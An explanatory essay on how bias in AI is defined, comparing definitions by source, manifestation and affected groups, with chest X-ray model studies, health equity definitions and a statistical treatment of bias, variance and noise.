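# How bias in AI is defined: source, manifestation and affected groups in machine learning and healthcare

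## What "bias" meant before AI, and the terms needed to compare definitions

In writing about artificial intelligence, "bias" usually means that a system's outputs lean in a direction they should not, but authors disagree about what that involves. Some mean that the outputs are systematically wrong, some that the system works better for one group of people than for another, and some that it treats a group unjustly. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed ten years of papers on AI bias from four leading computer science venues and found that 155 of the 189 gave no working definition of the word. Papers on medical AI have a further difficulty because medicine had its own uses for "bias" long before AI.

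### One chest X-ray model, two readings

CheXzero is a model that detects disease in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested it on 666 X-rays from Stanford that three radiologists had also read. One of their measures was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. CheXzero reached 0.938 for fluid around the lungs, 0.919 for lung opacity and 0.917 for an enlarged heart and central chest, performing as well as the radiologists or better.

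When the patients were then split into groups, the model labelled ill patients in a much larger collection from Boston healthy more often if they were women, Black, or aged 18 to 40, and more often still if they were Black women. Yang and colleagues call this error underdiagnosis, because a patient wrongly labelled healthy may wait longer for treatment. On the Stanford images, the radiologists had smaller gaps between groups than the model did. In a Spanish collection, the gap between women and men reached 24.1 percentage points for one finding, multiple nodules.

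Many readers would call CheXzero biased, but others could accept every number and still disagree. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) gives them some support. The study built 117 chest X-ray models, not including CheXzero, and compared race groups within each of two hospitals. No model's AUROC differed significantly by race in either hospital, but false alarm rates did. An X-ray counts as showing disease when the model's score is above a cut-off, which is the same for every patient. At that cut-off, false alarm rates differed significantly between race groups for 107 models in one hospital, with a median gap of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and for 54 models in the other, with a median gap of 6. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease.

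On this account, the models separate ill from healthy patients about equally well in every group, though there may be a difference that did not reach statistical significance. Some groups' scores are higher overall, so a single cut-off is stricter for some groups than for others. Yang and colleagues' results look similar, in that the groups with more missed disease on the Boston X-rays had fewer false alarms. The second reader can therefore say that the model distinguishes disease well enough in every group and that someone put the cut-off in the wrong place, which a hospital can change without retraining the model. The first reader can answer that the pneumonia was still missed, whatever the cause. More data would not settle this argument, because they mean different things by "bias".

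The example is not an isolated case. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that chest X-ray studies have repeatedly found gaps between groups in how much disease a model detects. However, not every study finds such gaps. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI did about as well as the first human reader across age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, although two of the subgroups had too few cancers for a firm conclusion.

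### From a slant to a statistician's error

English took "bias", meaning a slant, from the French *biais* in the early 1500s. The Oxford English Dictionary's first example, from 1530, concerns hose, according to Grammarphobia's *Our slant on 'bias'* (2017). A geometry book of 1551 uses "bias line" for the diagonal of a square, and dressmakers still cut cloth on the bias.

By 1570, "bias" was a term in the game of bowls, where the ball curves as it rolls. Makers once loaded the ball with a weight, but by 1895, according to Brewer's dictionary entry *Bias*, they flattened it on one side instead. Players used "bias" for both the ball's lopsidedness and the curve it produced, and Aronson, in *A Word About Evidence*, derives all the other modern meanings from the one in bowls. A bowl's bias is not a defect, because every player knows about it and aims accordingly.

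People began using "bias" to describe people almost as soon as they used it to describe balls. In 1571 George Buchanan wrote of Mary, Queen of Scots, coming "to her own byace", meaning her natural inclination, and by 1646 "biased" could mean prejudiced. Shakespeare used "bias" eleven times, by Aronson's count, mostly in this figurative sense.

Statisticians began using the term much later. The OED's first statistical example, from July 1900, concerns fives and sixes that turned up "more frequently than they should do". It almost certainly comes from Pearson's *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable* (1900), which appeared that month in the journal the OED cites. University of St Andrews' *Earliest Known Uses of Some of the Words of Mathematics (B)* cites a slightly older use, from 1897, when the statistician A. L. Bowley wrote of biased and unbiased errors, where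 the unbiased ones average out to zero. Ghosh and Wilson suggest that the idea of bias as a bad thing in statistics possibly began with Ronald Fisher. That looks too late, because Fisher was seven when Bowley's article came out.

Grand Valley State University's *Bias* reproduces the OED entry for "bias", which lists prejudice (3a) and the systematic distortion of a statistical result (3b) as separate senses. Sense 3b doesn't imply that anyone has been wronged. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads a kilogram heavy is biased in this sense.

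Papers on medical AI also contain several technical uses that have little to do with either career:

- The bias term in a neural network is a constant that the network adds to the weighted sum of a unit's inputs.
- The bias field in an MRI scan is a smooth drift in brightness across the image, which comes from unevenness in the scanner's magnetic fields and receiving coils.
- In electronics a bias is a voltage that engineers apply to a device such as a transistor, a sense that Merriam-Webster's *Bias* includes even in its definition for children.
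- Cognitive bias, in psychology, is human behaviour that departs from a theoretical model of rational choice. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, point out that this makes it relative to the model: a dislike of risk is a bias against one theory of choice and perhaps none against another.

### Training, labels and proxies

Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give the standard account of how developers train a predictive model. They start from a set of past cases. Each case *i* has features *x*ᵢ, such as a patient's age and blood results or the pixels of an X-ray, and a label *y*ᵢ, the recorded answer, say 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. The model is a function *f* with many adjustable numbers, the weights, and it turns features into an output *f*(*x*ᵢ). Training is a search for the weights that bring outputs and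 labels closest together, most commonly by making this sum as small as possible:

L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

If the label is 1 and the model's output is 0.7, the case adds 0.09 to the sum. An output of 0.2 would add 0.64. The computer keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the sum, and the developers then test the model on cases not used in training.

The formula does not include the patient's actual condition. Training treats the label as the truth, but labels can be wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues, for example, counted a finding as absent if the record did not mention it. If the original radiologist overlooked a fracture, the label is therefore "no fracture", and training penalizes a model that detects it. CheXzero's developers trained it without labels of this kind, but Yang and colleagues still needed labels to test it, so labelling errors that affect one group more than others could distort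 the gaps they measured.

A label can also be accurate but record a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. For example, a hospital that wants to know which patients most need care may have no record of need, so it may train its model to predict the cost of their care instead. Patients who receive less care than they need will then look healthier than they are.

A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. Hellström and colleagues explain that deleting a protected attribute from a model's features may not prevent unequal treatment, because other features, such as area code, may correlate so strongly with race that they act as proxies for it. In medical images, the attribute may not be a separate feature that can be deleted. Yang and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to CheXzero's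 internal representation of 480 X-rays and could identify Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 and women with an AUROC of 0.92. Three radiologists looking at the same images did barely better than chance at identifying race.

It is harder to say whether the model uses this information when it misses disease. Yang and colleagues think it could explain the gaps. But Lotfinia and colleagues found the same pattern of race differences with a randomly initialised image encoder, which had no training before they fitted a classifier to its output. At least, such gaps do not seem to require a model that has learned to detect race during earlier training.

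### Four measures of performance

Suppose a model scores 200 patients. Doctors read each score as the patient's probability of disease and call back everyone who scores 25% or more.

| Model's score | Patients | Ill | Healthy | Decision at a 25% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 95 | Clear |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 | Clear |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 18 | Call back |
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 2 | Call back |
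| All | 200 | 40 | 160 | |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model catches, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The other 25% is the false negative rate, which Yang and colleagues compare between groups. Specificity is the share of healthy patients the model clears, here 140 of 160, or 87.5%, which leaves a false positive rate of 12.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of called-back patients who are ill, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Calibration is the agreement between scores and actual frequencies. Of the 30 patients with a score of 40%, 12 are ill, which is 40%. Every other row also matches, so this model is perfectly calibrated.

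Moving the cut-off to 50% lowers sensitivity to 45% and raises specificity to about 99% and positive predictive value to 90%. Calibration does not change, and the AUROC for this table is 0.86 at any cut-off. The second reader of the CheXzero results had this in mind.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. In *Real-World Validation of an AI-Based Opportunistic Osteoporosis Risk Stratification Tool*, a chest X-ray model had a sensitivity of 69.67% and a specificity of 84.64%, both lower than in the table above, yet its positive predictive value was 82.66%. The reported rates imply that about half of those patients had osteoporosis, whereas one in five patients in the table was ill.

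### Health equity

Medical authors often criticize a biased model for damaging health equity. They tend to use the definition from *Defining equity in health* (Braveman and Gruskin, 2003), which says equity is the absence of systematic disparities in health, or in its major social causes, between groups that differ in underlying social advantage, meaning wealth, power or prestige. An inequity puts people who are already badly off at a further disadvantage.

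Many health differences fall outside this definition. Adler (2006), in *Overview of Health Disparities*, uses Braveman and Gruskin's example that young people are healthier than old people, which is not unfair. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), quoted in *Defining health equity*, instead defines equity as a state where everyone has "a fair and just opportunity" to reach their highest level of health. An investigator using Braveman and Gruskin's definition would compare how healthy groups are, while one using the CDC's would compare the chances people had, which are harder to measure.

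The choice of definition affects which of CheXzero's gaps count as inequities. Yang and colleagues list younger patients among the marginalised groups, alongside women and Black patients. Under Braveman and Gruskin's definition, a gap that harms Black women is a clear candidate for inequity. To say the same of a gap that harms 30-year-olds, one would first have to argue that they have less wealth, power or prestige than 85-year-olds.

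### Definition, classification and metric

A definition of bias states what bias is, a classification sorts it into kinds, and a metric measures it. Papers often give a classification or a metric where the reader needs a definition.

In their paper, Hellström and colleagues mainly classify biases. They distinguish many types, including sampling bias, in which the data contain too many or too few people of some kind, and annotator bias, in which the people who label the data pass on their prejudices. A developer can usefully check for each item on such a list without asking what makes them all biases.

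They also describe a metric for image captions, which counts how often a word such as "cooking" occurs with "woman" and with "man", then divides each count by the total. If "cooking" occurs with "woman" 60 times and with "man" 40 times, the score for "woman" is 0.6, and anything above 0.5 indicates bias. A definition of bias is needed to justify using an even split as the comparison, because the captions might accurately describe who was cooking. Most of the 155 papers that Ghosh and Wilson criticize give a mathematical measure but no account of what it measures.

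Yang and colleagues' metric subtracts one group's rate of missed findings from another's, and it can show a large gap even where the definition may not apply. One of its most extreme results was a 100% gap for tracheostomy tubes between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. But anyone at the bedside can see a breathing tube in the neck, so it is unclear whose diagnosis the model would have delayed.

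### Descriptive and normative claims

"The model misses disease more often in Black women than in white men" is a descriptive statement about what is the case, and a count can confirm or refute it. "The model wrongs Black women" is a normative statement about how things ought to be. "The model is biased against Black women" can be either, and a writer can shift from the descriptive meaning to the normative one without noticing.

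Traag and Waltman use poker to show that "bias" can mean several things. Suppose a study finds that women play better than men on average and reports a gender bias. This could mean that someone has misjudged the players' true skill, that the play departs from a model of optimal poker, or that players treat one sex unfairly. In their view, a difference alone is not a bias, and whether an effect is justified is an ethical question that data cannot answer. They observe that an unconscious preference for articles by men may be called a bias, but nobody says this of an unconscious preference for apples over pears, because no ideal requires people to like the two fruits equally.

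People who work on medical AI disagree on both descriptive and normative questions about bias. Aquino, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, interviewed 72 clinicians, developers, regulators and others. Most thought bias was a real problem. One clinician said radiology had none, because "a rib fracture is a rib fracture" whatever the patient's race. That is a descriptive claim, and Yang and colleagues' results count against it. An entrepreneur conceded the bias but asked whether doctors were any better. That question is partly descriptive too, and CheXzero did worse than the radiologists. X-ray data cannot settle the normative question of how large a gap patients should have to accept in return for a quicker or cheaper reading.

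## The three elements that most definitions share

In *Bias by Design?* (2025), Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés describe their work for AI4HealthyAging, a Spanish national project that develops AI for age-related conditions such as Parkinson's disease and hearing loss. Their task was to find biases in the way the project collected its clinical data, so they had to decide what would count as a bias. They found no standard definition. They did notice that the definitions in circulation tend to name the same three elements:

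- the source of the bias, such as an algorithm, a system or an error
- its manifestation, such as discrimination, unequal impacts or wrong predictions
- the affected entities, such as individuals, patients or underrepresented groups

They support this with a table of four definitions, with each element highlighted in its own colour. The comparison is a short section of a paper about data collection, not a survey of the field. Still, splitting definitions into these three elements brings out differences that are easy to miss when reading them whole.

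### The four definitions

Arias-Duart and colleagues class two of their definitions as general and two as medical. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei (2021) give one of the general definitions in *Algorithmic bias*, a literature review for information systems researchers. They say algorithmic bias occurs when an algorithm's outputs help or harm some individuals or groups more than others without justification. The other definition is also classed as general, although Hanna and colleagues published it in a medical journal, *Modern Pathology*, in 2025. They define bias as systematic and unfair favouritism or prejudice in an AI system, which may lead to discrimination.

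In healthcare, Panch, Mattie and Atun (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic bias*, say they are the first to define algorithmic bias for health systems. They say it occurs when using an algorithm worsens existing inequities and so harms equity in health systems. They list seven kinds of inequity, from socioeconomic status to sexual orientation. Koçak, Ponsiglione, Stanzione and colleagues (2024), writing for radiologists in *Bias in artificial intelligence for medical imaging*, define bias as systematic errors that separate a model's prediction from the truth and may harm all patients or only some.

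| Definition | Source | Manifestation | Affected entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei | "the outputs of an algorithm" | Unequal benefit or disadvantage | "certain individuals or groups" |
| Hanna and colleagues | Favouritism or prejudice "in AI systems" | "discriminatory outcomes" | Empty |
| Panch and colleagues | "the application of an algorithm", acting on existing inequities | Larger inequities | No people, only seven characteristics such as race |
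| Koçak and colleagues | "systematic errors" | "distance between prediction and truth" | "all or some patients" |

The only plainly empty cell is the one for affected entities in Hanna and colleagues' definition. The definition mentions discrimination, which implies that someone is affected, but it doesn't specify whether that means patients, hospital staff or anyone at all. Panch and colleagues' cell is borderline because they list the characteristics along which society is unequal but leave the reader to infer which patients are disadvantaged, such as those who are poor or disabled.

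Every definition has an entry in the source column, but most entries don't explain where the bias comes from. An algorithm's outputs and "in AI systems" are only places where bias appears. In Koçak and colleagues' definition, the systematic error is arguably the bias itself, and its cause is missing. Only Panch and colleagues point to something outside the AI system, the inequities that existed before it was used.

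The other authors also discuss causes, but leave them out of their definitions. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei, for example, describe a feedback loop in predictive policing. Officers record more crime where they patrol more, the algorithm uses those records to send more patrols to the same streets, and the officers there record still more crime. Leaving out such causes is sensible, since a definition that listed them would need revising whenever someone found a new one.

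The entries in the manifestation column also differ in kind. The distance between prediction and truth is a property of a model's answers, and a developer can measure it for one group of patients or for all patients together. Identifying unequal benefit requires comparing at least two people or groups, and identifying a growing inequity also requires comparing them before and after the algorithm came into use.

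These differences can change whether a particular model counts as biased. CheXzero, the chest X-ray model that missed disease more often in Black women, is biased by Koçak and colleagues' definition because it makes systematic errors that could harm patients. That would be true even if it missed disease equally often in everyone. Under Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's definition, one would first have to ask whether anything justifies the gap. Under Panch and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on who, if anyone, read the X-rays before. Radiologists had smaller gaps than CheXzero on the Stanford X-rays, so a hospital that replaced them with the model would probably make an inequity worse. In a clinic with no radiologist, the alternative to CheXzero is leaving X-rays unread, so the model might count as unbiased.

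### Definitions outside the table

With only four definitions, the pattern could be chance. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 467 papers, has a definition that fits well. It defines AI bias as a systematic leaning for or against people with certain attributes, such as sex or race, that can arise at any stage of an AI system's development and may put some people at a disadvantage. This includes all three elements, although "any stage" barely narrows down the source.

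Liu and colleagues define the manifestation in two different ways. They write in their main text that the leaning "may" disadvantage someone, but in their glossary that bias in general results in disadvantage. A model that leans towards one group without consequences for anybody is therefore biased under the first definition but not the second.

*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* also fits this pattern, and the source is again just the model. It defines bias as differences between subgroups in a predictive model's results or performance that may lead to different allocations or outcomes.

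*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) departs further from the pattern. It defines bias as systematic differences in a system's behaviour between groups that no clinically or operationally relevant factor justifies. The definition includes no source beyond the system itself, and the affected entities need not be people. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant gives large academic centres more complete advice on configuring software than it gives small community sites.

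*Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a paper on global health, defines bias in an algorithm as a systematic error or an unexpected tendency to "favor one outcome over another". This definition leaves out the affected entities, since it mentions outcomes but not the patients or others who could be worse off.

Zhai and Krajcik (2022), in *Pseudo AI Bias*, made a comparison of their own and ended up with a different list. They work in science education, and they collected definitions from the Oxford English Dictionary, a dictionary of cognitive science, an online science dictionary and Wikipedia. They concluded that bias has three properties in every field:

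- deviation, meaning a gap between observations and the ground truth
- being systematic, as opposed to random
- a tendency to favour or oppose some idea or entity over others

In Zhai and Krajcik's list, deviation belongs under manifestation, and tendency partly covers affected entities, though the affected entity can also be an idea. The list omits source, even though the paper is largely about sources. Zhai and Krajcik complain that people blame AI for faults that come from users who misapply a system or misread its output. They call these faults "pseudo AI bias". In their view, we need to know the source of a bias to decide whether to attribute it to the AI, but not to define bias.

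Their method also shows how easily a comparison can make definitions seem to agree. In the Oxford English Dictionary, the definition of bias as prejudice doesn't include a ground truth, and the statistical definition doesn't include favouring anybody. One gets all three properties only by combining the senses, so a person could be biased in either sense without having all three.

Later in their review, Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei write that all definitions of algorithmic bias share two elements: the outputs deviate from some principle of equality, and they do so systematically and repeatably. Like Zhai and Krajcik, they include the requirement that bias be systematic, which Arias-Duart and colleagues leave out. Of the nine definitions discussed so far (the four in the table and five others), six include this requirement. That is about as many as identify who is affected, and far more than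 identify a cause. The requirement distinguishes a model that misreads one X-ray from a model that keeps misreading the same kind of X-ray.

Manifestation is the only element that all nine definitions include in a usable form. Many, especially in medical papers, also include affected entities. Only Panch and colleagues' definition and, very broadly, Liu and colleagues' include a source, meaning where the bias comes from and not merely the system that has it.

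### Why the definitions look alike

Arias-Duart and colleagues don't explain the convergence, so any explanation is a conjecture.

Definitions may share these elements because they descend from a common source. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) was, its authors believed, the first comprehensive treatment of the subject. It defines biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some individuals or groups in favour of others, as quoted in a summary by the software company Atomic Object. It also sorts biases into three categories by source. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias from the context in which people use the system. The paper therefore contained all three elements almost thirty years before Arias-Duart and colleagues identified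 them.

Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's definition could easily derive from Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition. Both compare individuals or groups with others, and the newer one uses "without a justified reason" where the older one uses "unfairly". The other definitions are harder to trace. Panch and colleagues present theirs as new, and the 1996 paper is not among their 15 references. They could have absorbed the idea indirectly, but there is no sign of it in their wording. Koçak and colleagues' definition, based on distance from the truth, has an obvious precedent in statistics, where people wrote about biased errors a century before Friedman and Nissenbaum.

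The evidence of copying from Panch and colleagues is stronger. *Bias in AI-based models for medical applications* (Mittermaier, Raza and Kvedar, 2023) describes bias as compounding existing inequities, then gives the same seven characteristics in the same order. *Data over dialogue* (2025), on whether AI will humanise medicine, quotes the definition outright. Both leave out the ending about health systems. All three papers use one definition, so they should not be counted as separate definitions that happen to agree.

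A second, practical explanation is that someone fixing a biased system needs to know where to intervene (source), what to measure (manifestation) and whom to protect (affected entities). Liu and colleagues' glossary supports this. It sorts repair methods by whether developers apply them to the data, during training or afterwards, lists metrics, and has an entry for the attributes that put people at risk of bias. Most of the papers they reviewed (267 of 467) identified bias as a step towards reducing it.

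This explanation fits the affected entities and the manifestation better than the source. If authors wrote definitions to guide repair, the source would probably be the most specific part, but it is the vaguest. Research practice is no more precise about the source. Liu and colleagues found that some papers tried to work out the causes and mechanisms of a bias, but that most of these remained elusive. The practical need to repair bias probably explains why papers on medical AI list stages, metrics and groups, but that doesn't show that it shaped their definitions of bias.

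Arias-Duart and colleagues cite 14 works on how to define or classify bias, but their table has definitions from only four, and they don't say how they chose them. The ten they left out include a 2025 review by Hasanzadeh and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*, which they use only for the stages at which bias enters a system. They may have favoured definitions that contain the three elements without intending to, since a definition with obvious parts works better in a colour-coded table. Nothing suggests that they did this deliberately.

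Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's review is a clearer case of selection producing agreement, because they describe their screening in detail. They started with 227 papers and kept those that were mainly about algorithmic bias and treated it as social bias built into algorithms. This excluded, for example, research on bias in predicting how soil absorbs water. They then removed the highly technical papers, which left 56. Papers chosen this way will naturally define bias in terms of people. The review's later statement that all definitions involve a departure from equality is therefore much better supported for those 56 papers than for the rest of machine learning.

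The three elements are also so broad that almost any sentence about one thing harming another would contain them. A definition of food poisoning, for example, will normally mention contaminated food (the source), an illness (the manifestation) and the people who ate the food (the affected entities). This breadth, together with the small sample, seems enough to explain the pattern in the table. Descent from earlier definitions is still needed to explain why particular definitions share particular words.

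### The standard that definitions leave out

Calling a system biased means comparing it with a standard. A scale may read too high compared with the true weight, and a loan algorithm may reject too many women compared with some idea of how many it should reject. Arias-Duart and colleagues' three elements don't include this standard, but two people who agree on the source, the manifestation and the affected entities can still disagree about whether there is a bias if they use different standards.

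Of the four definitions in their table, only Koçak and colleagues' has an explicit standard, the truth. The truth can be hard to establish, as the errors in X-ray labels show. Hanna and colleagues use fairness as their standard but don't define it. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei require a "justified reason" for unequal impacts but don't say what would count as one.

Later in their review, Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei propose an overarching definition of algorithmic bias as "a systematic deviation from equality" in an algorithm's outputs. This is a different standard from the one they started with. Suppose a hospital deliberately uses an algorithm that offers extra appointments to patients from poor districts because they have missed out on care. The algorithm is biased by the later definition because the appointments are unequal, but it isn't by the earlier one, as long as the missed care is a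 good reason. They acknowledge this difficulty, reporting that philosophers disagree about what to equalise (welfare, resources or capabilities) and about whether inequalities that result from people's free choices are acceptable. They add that, on John Rawls's view of justice, an algorithm that gives more to underprivileged groups may not be biased.

Panch and colleagues imply their standard in the verb "compounds". An algorithm compounds an inequity only if it makes the inequity larger, so the standard is the amount of inequity that already existed. Read strictly, this means that an algorithm that exactly reproduces a hospital's existing inequities is not biased, and neither is one that creates an inequity where there was none, for instance between patients scanned on old machines and patients scanned on new ones. They probably didn't intend this, since they write in their conclusion that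 if bias exists in society, algorithms will represent it, which suggests that reproducing an inequity is enough to count as bias.

Panch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear standard of fairness, and they illustrate the problem with an image search for "CEO". Women made up 11% of the results when, by the paper's figures, 20% of US chief executives were women. They ask whether the search was biased or merely reflected the available data. The results were 9 percentage points below the actual share of women. Correcting them to 20% would satisfy a standard of accuracy but still leave them 30 points short of equal representation.

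Liu and colleagues define fairness as the opposite of bias and AI fairness as the absence of AI bias, so the standard is hard to work out even from their glossary. Their examples are more useful. One is MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), a score that affects who receives a liver transplant. It relies partly on creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to judge how well the kidneys are working. Women typically have less creatinine than men, but MELD applies the same reference level to both sexes, so it underestimates kidney trouble in women and lowers their chance of a transplant. MELD would be unbiased if the standard were identical treatment. Liu and colleagues call it biased, so their standard must be either the true state of women's kidneys or an equal chance of a liver for equally ill patients.

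Authors with different standards can read the same case in opposite ways. Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei mention that Amazon stopped using an algorithmic hiring system after discovering gender bias in it. Zhai and Krajcik also discuss Amazon's recruiting tool, but they object to calling it biased on the evidence available. They argue that favouring men doesn't prove bias until someone compares the tool's choices with the ground truth, meaning the candidates who met the recruiting criteria. For that comparison, they would want to know how many men and women applied and how often the tool was wrong about each. Both pairs of authors agree that the source is the tool, that it favoured men, and that the people affected were women looking for jobs, but they apply different standards. Zhai and Krajcik's standard is less neutral than it sounds, because a company's recruiting criteria can themselves be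 unfair to women.

The definition in the framework for regulated software is better than most on this point because it requires "clinically or operationally relevant factors" to justify any difference between groups. A tester then at least knows what sort of reason to look for. For example, a system that sends mammogram reminders mostly to women easily meets the requirement. In harder cases, someone still has to decide which factors are relevant, but others can see and dispute that decision.

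### Whether all four definitions imply a moral judgement

Arias-Duart and colleagues also claim that their four definitions imply a normative judgement that the outcomes of bias are "undesirable, unjust, or detrimental to certain individuals or groups". They conclude that biased outcomes are more than technical errors.

Three of the definitions clearly treat bias as more than a difference. Hanna and colleagues use the word "unfair". Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei exclude justified differences, so calling something biased under their definition means that it can't be justified. Panch and colleagues refer to inequities, which are more than differences in the sense that Arias-Duart and colleagues borrow from Braveman and Gruskin.

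Koçak and colleagues' definition is the one whose fit is doubtful. Whether a prediction is far from the truth is a descriptive question, and a researcher with good enough labels can answer it without any view about justice. The definition fits only because its last part mentions possible detriment to patients, and Arias-Duart and colleagues wrote "undesirable, unjust, *or* detrimental", so detriment alone is enough. The fit is still weak, because the detriment is only potential and a patient can be worse off without anyone having treated her unjustly. Koçak and colleagues also don't keep this part throughout their paper. In the section on how to define bias, they call it the distance between a prediction and the actual value of the target variable, with no mention of patients.

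The word "error" is normative, because calling a prediction an error implies that it should have been different. The "should" here concerns accuracy, as it does for a bathroom scale that always reads a kilogram heavy.

The next step in Arias-Duart and colleagues' argument is weaker. They write that the normative judgement "aligns closely" with health equity, which is about disparities between groups with more and less social advantage. Koçak and colleagues, however, define bias to include harm to "all or some patients". A model that measures every patient's tumours as three millimetres too small is biased on their definition, and it may be dangerous, since doctors could treat everyone too late. Yet it creates no disparity between groups, so it isn't a health equity problem. Of the two definitions in the table that Arias-Duart and colleagues class as medical, only one is specifically about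 equity.

Sources outside the table openly disagree about the claim. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes algorithmic bias as "independent of ethics", a mathematical consequence of an algorithm and its data. On this view, people first find the bias and then use ethical or legal principles to decide whether it is unfair. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) similarly holds that not all bias is unethical or unfair, so somebody has to judge whether a biased outcome amounts to unfair discrimination. The hospital readmission study's definition doesn't mention unfairness either. By contrast, *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence* reports that models whose performance differs systematically between subgroups are considered "biased or unfair", as if the two words were interchangeable.

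Arias-Duart and colleagues don't consistently hold to their claim that bias always implies bad outcomes. In their recommendations, they cite research according to which bias can be desirable or undesirable. Their example is that including patients' sex may improve predictions of cardiovascular disease, but in other cases may reinforce harmful assumptions, such as those drawn from women's higher reported rates of depression. They most likely use "bias" in two senses, one for an unfair outcome and one for any systematic dependence on a characteristic like sex.

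A person can believe that biased medical AI is a moral problem without including that judgement in the definition of bias. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, for instance, describes addressing bias as both a technical requirement and a moral obligation, which is a statement about what people should do once they have found bias. Whether a definition includes a moral judgement matters most to the people who have to identify bias. Under Koçak and colleagues' definition, a hospital's data team can report that a model is biased as soon as it has the error rates. Under Kordzadeh and Ghasemaghaei's, the team can report only a difference until someone decides whether it is justified, and the team may have neither the authority nor the training to decide that.

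## Bias as systematic error

Under an error definition, a system is biased when its outputs differ systematically from the truth. Koçak and colleagues, for example, define bias as the "distance between prediction and truth".

The best argument for defining bias as systematic error is that anyone can check the result. To test a model that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, an analyst subtracts each actual stay from the predicted one and averages the differences. If the result is two days, the model overestimates stays by two days on average, and a colleague with different views about justice will get the same figure. The method works just as well on a rain forecast, where there may be no disadvantaged group. It also catches faults that harm all patients equally, which a comparison between groups would miss. Even *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), a paper that looks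 to social theory for alternatives to the idea of bias, describes statistical conceptions as the most straightforward to put into practice.

### Bias, variance and noise

Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the definition that statisticians use. The bias of an estimate is its expected value minus the true value:

bias = E(g) − t

Here g is the estimate, t is the true value, and E(g) is the average of g over endless repetitions. Traag and Waltman mention a textbook case, the simple sample variance. Suppose someone measures the blood pressure of five patients and averages the squared distances from those patients' own mean. The result will underestimate the population variance by 20% on average, because the mean comes from the same five readings and so lies closer to them than the population's mean does. This is a bias in the full statistical sense, although it treats nobody unfairly. Dividing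 by four instead of five removes it.

Statisticians care about bias partly because it is one component of the total error. Suppose a blood pressure monitor reads 3 points too high on average, and its readings scatter around that average with a variance of 4. Any single error is the reading's distance from the monitor's own average plus that average's distance from the truth:

g − t = (g − E(g)) + (E(g) − t)

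Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross-term. The cross-term averages out to zero, because readings fall above and below their own average by the same total amount. What remains is:

E[(g − t)²] = (E(g) − t)² + E[(g − E(g))²]

Squared error equals squared bias plus variance, which for this monitor is 9 + 4 = 13. In practice, nobody can compare the monitor with the true value, only with a reference reading that has its own random scatter. If that scatter has a variance of 1, the measured squared error rises to 14. The extra 1 is noise in the reference reading, so improving the monitor cannot remove it.

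Averaging repeated readings reduces random error but not systematic error. Averaging 100 readings, for example, cuts the variance from 4 to 0.04, but the squared bias is still 9.

In machine learning, bias as systematic error is defined over repeated training. Suppose developers train the same kind of model on many different samples of patients, then run every version on one new patient. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, and variance is how much the predictions vary between versions. Noise is the variation in outcomes that the features can't explain, as when two patients have identical records and only one develops sepsis.

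Turney notes that reducing bias usually increases variance, and vice versa. An unbiased model can therefore have a larger error than a biased one. For example, a simple model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 1 has a squared error of 2, while a flexible model with no bias and a variance of 4 has a squared error of 4.

This analysis can also help to explain gaps between groups. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits the difference between two groups' error rates into differences in noise, bias and variance. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of women and 12% of men, with these components:

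| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| Men | 8 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Gap | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Most of the gap is variance, which can result from having too few women in the training data, so adding more women's records would probably help. More records of the same kind would not help if most of the gap were noise. The paper proves that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal expected errors across them unless it uses additional information, such as a further blood test, or has more bias or variance than necessary.

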